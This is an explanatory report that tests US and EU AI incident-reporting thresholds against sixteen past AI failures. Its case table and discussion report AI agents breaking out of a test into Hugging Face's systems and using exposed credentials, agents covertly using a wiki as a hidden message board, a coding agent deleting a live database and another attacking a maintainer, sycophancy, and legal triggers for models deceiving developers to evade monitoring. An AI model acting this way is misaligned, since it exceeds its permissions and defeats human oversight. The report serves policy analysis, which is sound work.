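# Which past AI failures would reporting thresholds have captured?

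## How can a reporting threshold be tested on past AI failures?

A reporting threshold is the set of conditions an event must meet before a company has to report it to a government. Aviation and nuclear power have had such thresholds for decades, but AI has only recently acquired them. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require some AI companies to report some failures, and each law defines its threshold in different words. It is hard to tell from the wording alone which failures qualify. One way to find out is to take publicly known failures and ask whether the company would have had to report each one.

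Governments want these reports mainly to learn from them. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that officials who can compare reports can identify high-risk systems and keep a harm in one country from recurring in another. They wrote the paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The other common aim is to hold someone accountable for the harm, but an engineer who expects a report to bring a fine has a good reason not to volunteer one. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at nine safety-critical American industries and found that few reporting systems serve both aims, because the two usually call for opposite designs.

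News coverage and public archives already record many AI failures. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites 362 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, against 233 for 2024. But Wei and Heim point out that independent archives often lack the detail needed to learn safety lessons, and eight of the nine industries they examine also run other reporting systems. For most kinds of AI failure, the early signs appear almost entirely inside the company that built the model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that reports should be compulsory because this company has the least incentive to share those signs.

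### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count: harm to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is therefore a hazard.

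In these categories, health includes mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss. The paper also defines a higher tier, the serious AI incident, for deaths and other grave harms. Perset and Aranda kept the phrase "series of events" in that definition so that small incidents could add up to a serious one.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a near harm, but one that detects its own odd movement and shuts down usually isn't, because the safeguard worked. The database would count the first case as an incident, while the OECD would count it only as a hazard.

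Editors of the database check each submission for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The harm need not be catastrophic; an unjustified account suspension can qualify. By default, the guide excludes routine downtime, model errors that occur only in testing, and aggregate claims that can't be broken down into identifiable events. An allegation must be documented but need not be proven, because the editors do not decide who is right.

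*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU act and the Californian and New York laws leave "incident" undefined and instead define narrower terms ("serious incident" in the EU, "critical safety incident" in the two states). An entry in an incident database has no legal consequences for a company, whereas a legal definition creates a duty, and the company must work out for itself, often within days, whether that duty applies.

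### The parts of a threshold

A lawyer advising that company would break the definition into separate questions, roughly in this order.

1. Who must report? The duty falls on a particular kind of company. In California it falls on frontier developers, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A shop that rents a chatbot for its website is not one.
2. Which system failed? A company inside the law can still run products outside it, such as a smaller model or ordinary billing software.
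3. What kind of event was it? Some provisions list particular events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over it. Others accept any malfunction.
4. What harm followed? California's SB 53 speaks of catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and falls below both figures. A few provisions accept a raised risk in place of harm.
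5. What is the causal link? Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test: would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI? The OECD and EU definitions let an indirect link suffice. The question gets difficult when a person, say a hacker, stands between the model and the victim.
6. When does the company know? A deadline needs a starting point, and a developer may see its model give a dangerous answer without ever learning what the user did with it.
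7. How soon must it report? Sidhu and colleagues give the EU periods as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California allows fifteen days, cut to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The conditions are cumulative. An event that fails any one of them is not reportable, however clearly it meets the others. (The deadline is the odd one out, since an event can't really fail it. It matters here because it fixes how much the company could have known when the report fell due.)

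One failed condition is enough to show that the law would not have required a report. Someone testing the law should still check the remaining conditions, because an event that fails two of them will stay unreported after an amendment that fixes only one.

### The back-test

A researcher can test a reporting threshold by applying its legal definition to a past event as if the law had been in force that day, and checking whether the company would have owed a report. The researcher needs to state separately whether the law was actually in force, because otherwise "the company owed no report" could mean either that the definition did not cover the event or that the event happened before the law took effect.

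Gomez and colleagues have published the closest thing to a test of reporting thresholds on past AI failures. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident deserves international attention and applied them to ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and what evidence available at the time would have supported it. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They also varied the details of each incident to find the point at which its classification changed. Because they were asking whether governments should coordinate, rather than whether a company has a legal duty to report, their results don't apply directly to reporting laws. Those laws can still be tested by asking, as they did, what was known about each incident and when.

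To guard against hindsight, a fair back-test uses only the facts known by the reporting deadline, even if a fuller account came out later. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. If the deadline had run from the first announcement, a report due within 24 hours could not have drawn on the second announcement, but a report due within fifteen days could have.

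Applying a definition to a case gives one of three verdicts. The case is captured if the company clearly owed a report and missed if no report was due. It is arguable if the company owed a report on one reasonable reading of the text but not on another, and the useful part of that verdict is the word or phrase that the two readings interpret differently. Sometimes the doubt comes from missing public facts, such as how much computation went into a model. Those missing facts should be noted beside the verdict, because redrafting the law would not supply them.

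Any back-test depends on judgement calls, and Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might resolve theirs differently. A back-test also assumes that the company would have behaved the same way had a law been in force, but the company might have run its tests more carefully or kept fewer records of what went wrong.

### An easy example

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a traveller could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it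 was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The Air Canada case falls within a broad database definition because it involves a specific event, a person who lost money, and a finding that the person relied on the chatbot's answer. The AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 639*, under the date of the conversation. The OECD's public monitor of AI news also classes it as an incident, because of the financial loss. The explanation in the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) is labeled "AI generated", so it deserves little weight by itself, but it matches what Perset and Aranda wrote about financial harm. The second question on the lawyer's list may be harder to answer, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot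 this was, and a simple scripted menu would be a doubtful case of AI.

A threshold built on catastrophic harm, such as the one in SB 53, would have missed the Air Canada case for several reasons. Air Canada is an airline and does not train frontier models, so it would have had no duty to report even if the harm figure were lowered to a single dollar. No model of the required size was known to exist in November 2022, when the conversation took place. One passenger lost a few hundred dollars, less than a millionth of the property figure, and nobody was hurt. The law was also not yet in force, since California's governor approved it in September 2025, nearly three years after the conversation.

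Air Canada admitted on 8 February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A fifteen-day reporting deadline starting then would have fallen on 23 February 2023, almost a year before the tribunal's ruling. Under the rule about known facts, the back-test can therefore use Moffatt's screenshot and the airline's admission, but not the tribunal's finding of negligence. Excluding that finding does not change the result of the back-test in this case.

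The miss also doesn't show a defect in the law. A threshold is meant to leave things out, because if every wrong chatbot answer produced a report, officials would have no practical way to find the few that mattered. Legislators aimed SB 53 at catastrophes, and a disputed refund falls under consumer law, which worked in this case. A miss should count against a threshold only if the event was of the kind the law was written to catch, or gave early warning of one, and the government had no other dependable way to learn about it. People will disagree about the first condition because it depends on what they think the law is for.

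### The test set

The test set contains sixteen failures from 2022 to 2026, ranging from escapes during testing to leaks of private data. All are public, so the set leans towards failures that somebody disclosed or discovered. In the wiki case, for example, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a nearly dormant German programming wiki as a private message board (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged the incident after a Reuters report, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Six of the failures are also among the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues tested: the espionage campaign, the agent that attacked a maintainer, the school-shooting warning signs, the psychological harm, Grok's sexualised images and Moltbook.

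| Case | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026 | Models in an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| OpenAI agents' wiki edits | 2026 | Agents used a German programming wiki as a message board. |
| Anthropic's stray visa applications | 2026 | Stray visa applications came from Anthropic's AI. |
| Replit's deleted database | July 2025 | A coding agent deleted a customer's live database. |
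| Claude-assisted espionage | 2025 | State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to speed up spying in several countries. |
| Agent that attacked a maintainer | 2026 | A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. |
| Bing's "Sydney" | February 2023 | Microsoft's search chatbot made threats and declarations of love to users. |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 2025 | xAI's chatbot posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. |
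| Air Canada's chatbot | November 2022 | A website chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. |
| Warning signs before a school shooting | 2026 | OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent conversations that its systems had flagged. |
| GPT-4o sycophancy rollback | April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. |
| Psychological harm among ChatGPT users | Ongoing | Some users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. |
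| Grok's sexualised images | 2025 to 2026 | Users generated sexualised images of people, including minors, without consent. |
| ChatGPT leak | March 2023 | A software bug showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. |
| Indexed shared chats | 2025 | Search engines listed conversations that users had shared by link. |
| Moltbook database exposure | 2026 | Researchers reached an exposed database of email addresses and access tokens on a platform for AI agents. |

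The rows describe different kinds of cases. Replit's deletion was one event on one day. Grok's images came from thousands of users acting separately. The psychological harm among ChatGPT users has no start date and no single event, and Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of how to count harm that one model spreads across many people as an open problem, and existing definitions differ. Perset and Aranda's definition lets a series of events count together. Atherton and McGregor accept a bounded campaign as one incident but file a general pattern without identifiable cases as an "issue". A back-test has to use the unit of counting in the text being tested, so if a statute refers to a single incident, small harms cannot simply be added together to reach its threshold.

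## What do the US frontier AI laws and the proposed FRONTIER Act make reportable?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that requires developers to report some incidents. Only California's was in force at the start of December 2026. Its wording matters most because New York copied it, and a bill in Congress keeps its structure but drops two of its conditions.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes an event reportable as a critical safety incident if it meets any one of the four triggers in section 22757.11(d) of the state's Business and Professions Code.

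1. The weights trigger covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only where this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. The catastrophe trigger covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The loss-of-control trigger covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. The deception trigger covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count, and the model must deceive in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

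Every trigger except deception requires harm that has already happened. Under the weights and loss-of-control triggers, one injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Financial losses and deleted data don't count. Purely psychological harm probably doesn't either, given the word "bodily", but the statute defines neither "bodily injury" nor "loss of control".

Because the weights trigger requires an injury, it covers very few incidents, and it is hard to think of a realistic theft that would qualify within weeks. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the copying itself would injure nobody. If someone later used the stolen model to help poison a victim, the developer would have to report the theft only once it discovered the connection, which might take years or never happen.

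That leaves the deception trigger as the only one that could give early warning, and it has several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so misleading a customer or an outside website is not enough. The exception for evaluations depends on the words "this behavior". If a company designs a test to see whether a model will lie to its overseers, and the model lies, the company doesn't have to report it. If the company was testing something else, such as coding skill, and the model deceived its overseers anyway, the exception probably doesn't apply.

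The last condition is the vaguest. The statute gives no baseline for "materially increased" risk and no method of measuring it, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met. Two other clauses in SB 53 favour reporting in doubtful cases. One requires courts to construe the act liberally in line with its purposes, and the other, in the legislature's findings, refers to keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A liberal reading can broaden a vague phrase like this one, but it can't remove an injury requirement that the text plainly states.

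### Catastrophic risk and the "single incident"

The figures in SB 53 (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage) are only part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment, must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

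- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes many events that would qualify on the casualty or damage figures alone. If a model's mistaken dosing advice seriously injured 60 hospital patients in one morning, the event would exceed the casualty figure but fall outside the definition, because the model did none of the listed things. A cyberattack that human hackers direct closely has meaningful human oversight, so even $2 billion in damage would not qualify it unless the model also evaded someone's control.

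An attack that seriously injures 60 people can count as a "single incident". On the ordinary reading, harm to 60 people in their own conversations with the same chatbot does not, since each conversation is a separate incident. A lawyer could argue that the incident was the release of the faulty model and the conversations were its effects, but the bill's history weakens that argument. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, shows that the bill then referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later removed "scheme, or course of conduct", words that would have supported the lawyer's argument much better.

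SB 53 also excludes falls in share value, information that people could readily find elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government. A $5 billion fall in the value of a company's shares after an AI-driven breach would not count as property loss under the statute.

The catastrophe trigger is ambiguous about whether the harm itself must reach the figures, because it refers only to "harm" from a risk that materialises. An autonomous cyberattack capable of doing $1 billion in damage would arguably qualify even if it did only $10 million. The stricter reading, that the harm must reach the figures, seems better. If smaller harms were enough, any damage from a model that evaded control could qualify under the catastrophe trigger, and the injury requirement in the loss-of-control trigger would have almost no effect.

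### The second definition in the Labor Code

SB 53 has a second definition of "critical safety incident" in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which is part of the act's whistleblower protections. Its weights trigger covers "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as the death and bodily injury covered by the reporting definition. It also applies to foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) of any size, while the reporting definition covers only frontier models. The loss-of-control trigger requires death or bodily injury in both definitions.

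The wider Labor Code definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not expand what a company must report, so a theft of weights that cost a developer $100 million but hurt nobody would fit the definition and still not be reportable.

The two are easy to mix up. FindLaw publishes the Labor Code section on its own page, without noting that the reporting duty uses a different definition. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* cites the correct section but lists "loss of property" under loss of control, which neither California definition does. The July 2025 draft had similar wording, which may be where the phrase came from. If a coding agent escaped its developer's control and wiped a customer's records, Gluck's wording would arguably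 make the event reportable, but the enacted wording would not.

### Who must report in California, and how fast

Every frontier developer must report, whatever its revenue, including one that has only started training a model above the 10^26 compute threshold. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold. Only a "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, faces the civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

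The incident must also involve one of the developer's own frontier models. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that a compute threshold cannot account for AI agents, whose risks depend on their autonomy, their tools and where people deploy them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot observe what goes wrong.

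The developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline adds no new kind of reportable event, so a developer that foresees a deadly danger has no duty to report it under this rule unless the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Events involving model weights or loss of control count only once they have caused an injury.

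The report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The last item shows that the legislature did not mean to exempt failures inside a company. Large frontier developers also send the same office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries could mention a near miss, but no particular event obliges a company to write a summary.

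Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first anonymised summary. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how companies interpret the four triggers or whether anyone has filed a report. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, California's remaining work includes making sure that government gets enough information about serious incidents.

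### How the definition narrowed during 2025

Two months before the legislature passed it, SB 53 defined reportable incidents much more broadly. The version described in the committee's July analysis covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was injured. It covered loss of control that caused death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property". It also covered a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, whether or not this demonstrably increased catastrophic risk.

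Those versions were gone by September. The same committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology trade group opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and two other business groups opposed it outright.

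Other changes made the bill stricter. The casualty figure fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, and the committee's July amendments added the 24-hour rule. Those amendments would also have limited the whole reporting duty to developers with at least $100 million in revenue. The enacted law applies the duty to every frontier developer, though it covers far fewer events than the July version.

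The harm conditions exclude trivial incidents, but they also exclude serious breaches that injure no one, which are the events most likely to alert officials to an emerging risk while they can still act on it. The concern about trivial incidents is fair. Taken literally, "unauthorized access" includes an engineer who opens the wrong folder, and "deceptive techniques" might include a model that pretends its code passed a check. Without the harm conditions, developers worried about penalties would report such incidents, and a small state office would have to read the reports. The July text could have excluded these cases by requiring a serious breach instead of an injury.

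### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly narrowed. The version passed by legislators in June 2025 used a different term, "safety incident". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the term covered known cases of critical harm and events suggesting that a model could cause it, such as a model acting without a user's request. The National Law Review's list of safety incidents includes the escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. Many near misses would have met that definition.

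Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after a deal to rewrite it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the rewrite would largely align the law with California's language. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the old article with one whose four triggers match California's almost word for word, including the injury conditions and the "single incident" rule. Apart from differences in timing and territory, an event that falls outside California's definition will therefore also fall outside New York's.

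The New York and California laws differ mainly in timing. A New York developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that one has. If a hospital tells a developer on Monday that its model got out of control and changed a patient's medication, and that the patient died, and the developer's logs confirm this on Tuesday, the New York report is due on Friday. California allows 15 days from discovery, and the developer could argue that it had not "discovered" the incident until its investigation finished.

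Gluck correctly reads the New York standard as requiring action even without confirmed harm, but the developer must still reasonably believe that an incident meeting the definition has happened. For loss of control, this means believing that somebody died or was hurt, so a near miss doesn't have to be reported even if the company is certain it happened.

New York's law uses the same compute and revenue figures as California's. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. The maximum penalty, again only for large frontier developers, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

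New York also gives its regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, power to make rules. The office must use its annual reports, which begin in 2028, to recommend any changes the law needs. California's act is less flexible. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them.

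New York's public steps so far have been mostly administrative. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. The state's AI oversight office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). None of these steps changes what counts as an incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large frontier developers to register.

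Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and according to Chip Dispatch it takes effect in 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, groups it with the Californian and New York laws as similar measures. The clearest difference is that Illinois requires developers to undergo third-party evaluation, which the other two leave optional. CSIS also found that every current US bill it examined defines catastrophic risk by high casualty or economic figures. Past failures that would be reportable in California should therefore usually be reportable in Illinois, and those that would not be in California should usually not be in Illinois. This inference rests on the laws' general similarity, and a small difference in the wording of one trigger would be enough to make the results differ.

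### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill that would replace these state reporting rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the term "critical safety incident" and the same four triggers, but removes the injury condition from two of them.

| Trigger | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE | FRONTIER Act |
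|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, change or theft | Only with death or bodily injury | Any unauthorised access, change or theft |
| Catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Only with death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Only with death or bodily injury | Any loss of control |
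| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Three of the bill's four triggers therefore require no harm. One of them, the deception trigger, requires none in California's SB 53 either, and the bill keeps SB 53's demanding test of increased catastrophic risk. The bill differs from SB 53 mainly on weights and loss of control. Its weights trigger returns to the July 2025 draft of SB 53. Its loss-of-control trigger goes further than California's legislators ever did, since even the July draft required some injury or financial damage.

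The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", and this matters much more than it does under California's SB 53, where the injury condition settles most cases before anyone has to interpret the phrase. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether these cases are reportable would depend entirely on how the phrase is read. A broad reading would cover any model that gets out of the environment meant to contain it, even for a minute, while a narrow reading would cover only a model that its developer can no longer stop or correct.

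The bill sets no minimum duration or severity, which favours the broad reading. But its definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "evading control" for a model escaping its limits, and courts often assume that different words in one statute mean different things, which favours a narrower reading. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, clearly had escapes in mind. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, she mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (OpenAI's, in the Hugging Face breach) and called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A co-sponsor's press statement is weak evidence of what a statute means, but it shows what at least one of the bill's backers wanted from it.

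The bill also changes the catastrophe trigger slightly. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". A model that helped hackers build a destructive cyber weapon could therefore meet this trigger even if the hackers supervised it throughout, as long as a single incident reached the usual thresholds.

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had facts supporting a reasonable belief that it had occurred, as in New York, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Ordinary reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to set up the reporting system. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to report and would face penalties of up to $1 million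 per violation, with each day counted separately. In California and New York, a frontier developer with low revenue must report but faces no fine for failing to do so. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. If the bill passed, an unauthorised copy of a model's weights would become reportable nationwide even if nobody was harmed, and the narrower state definitions would no longer matter for most purposes.

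LegiScan's September entry, *US HB9925* (2026), shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral. Another House proposal from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

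## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act covers a much wider range of harm than the American laws. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, leads "directly or indirectly" to any one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
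- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident with one victim can qualify, because the definition sets no minimum number of casualties or financial loss. If a model's mistaken dosing advice put a single patient in intensive care, outcome (a) would cover it, but SB 53 would not.

The outcome must have happened, so a near miss falls outside the definition. Unlike the other clauses, the rights clause, (c), covers breaches of legal obligations, which can occur without any measurable injury or loss.

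The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the word broadly, giving misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. Almost any failure would count as an incident under this reading, so whether an incident is serious depends almost entirely on whether it led to one of the four outcomes.

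### What "indirectly" adds

The word "indirectly" means that an event can still count as a serious incident when a person acts between the AI system and the harm. In one of the draft guidance's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The company that made the system could not avoid reporting on the grounds that the physician made the final decision. In another example, recruitment software rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

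In its draft, the European Commission proposes a but-for test much like the one Atherton and McGregor use for their database, and accepts a probable causal link. The test covers only systems that people use for their intended purpose or misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm from a user's unexpected error doesn't count.

That limit is fairly clear for a medical scanner. It would exclude much less if the Commission applied it to a general-purpose chatbot, because almost any use falls within a chatbot's purpose, and people have misused chatbots in so many ways that a company would struggle to argue that a new misuse was unforeseeable. The draft guidance expressly leaves out general-purpose models, so whether and how the limit would apply to them remains open.

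### Two separate reporting duties

Two articles of the Act rely on this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring or biometric identification, to report serious incidents to a national regulator, the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models on the EU market. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Recital 115, an explanatory passage in the Act, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model".

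The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Independent experts led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for these companies. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

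A company can have both duties at once. If a frontier developer sells a CV-screening tool built on its own model, Article 55 covers the model and Article 73 covers the tool. Under a 2026 amendment, such a company sends both reports to the AI Office, which passes the Article 73 report on to the national authority.

The definition suits Article 73 better than Article 55, because it refers to an AI "system" while Article 55 concerns models. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office deals with this by applying the same four outcomes to the failure of a general-purpose model. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

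### Which duties apply now

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that failed in January 2026 to report a serious incident involving a newly released model would have broken the law, but the AI Office could not have acted until August.

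The AI Office has started to use its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported.

If a company put a model on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything the company later builds from the same original training run as the same model. A 2026 update to a 2024 model therefore seems to keep the 2027 deadline, even if the update caused the harm.

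The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems without mentioning Article 73. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of the companies that make them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

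Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them don't apply until late 2027. Article 111 supports this reading. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool sold in 2026 and never redesigned could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

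A back-test should therefore treat Article 55 as the EU duty in force, and use Article 73 only to show what it would capture once it binds companies.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for providers of general-purpose models, does set fixed deadlines. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information.

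| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", harming people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
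| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, even if it has no proof. For example, if a family's lawyer sent a developer a conversation in which its model encouraged a user to take a fatal overdose, the developer could not wait for the end of a coroner's inquest before reporting.

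Signatories of the European Commission's code also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems. The code's category of serious harm to health explicitly includes mental harm, which matters for chatbots.

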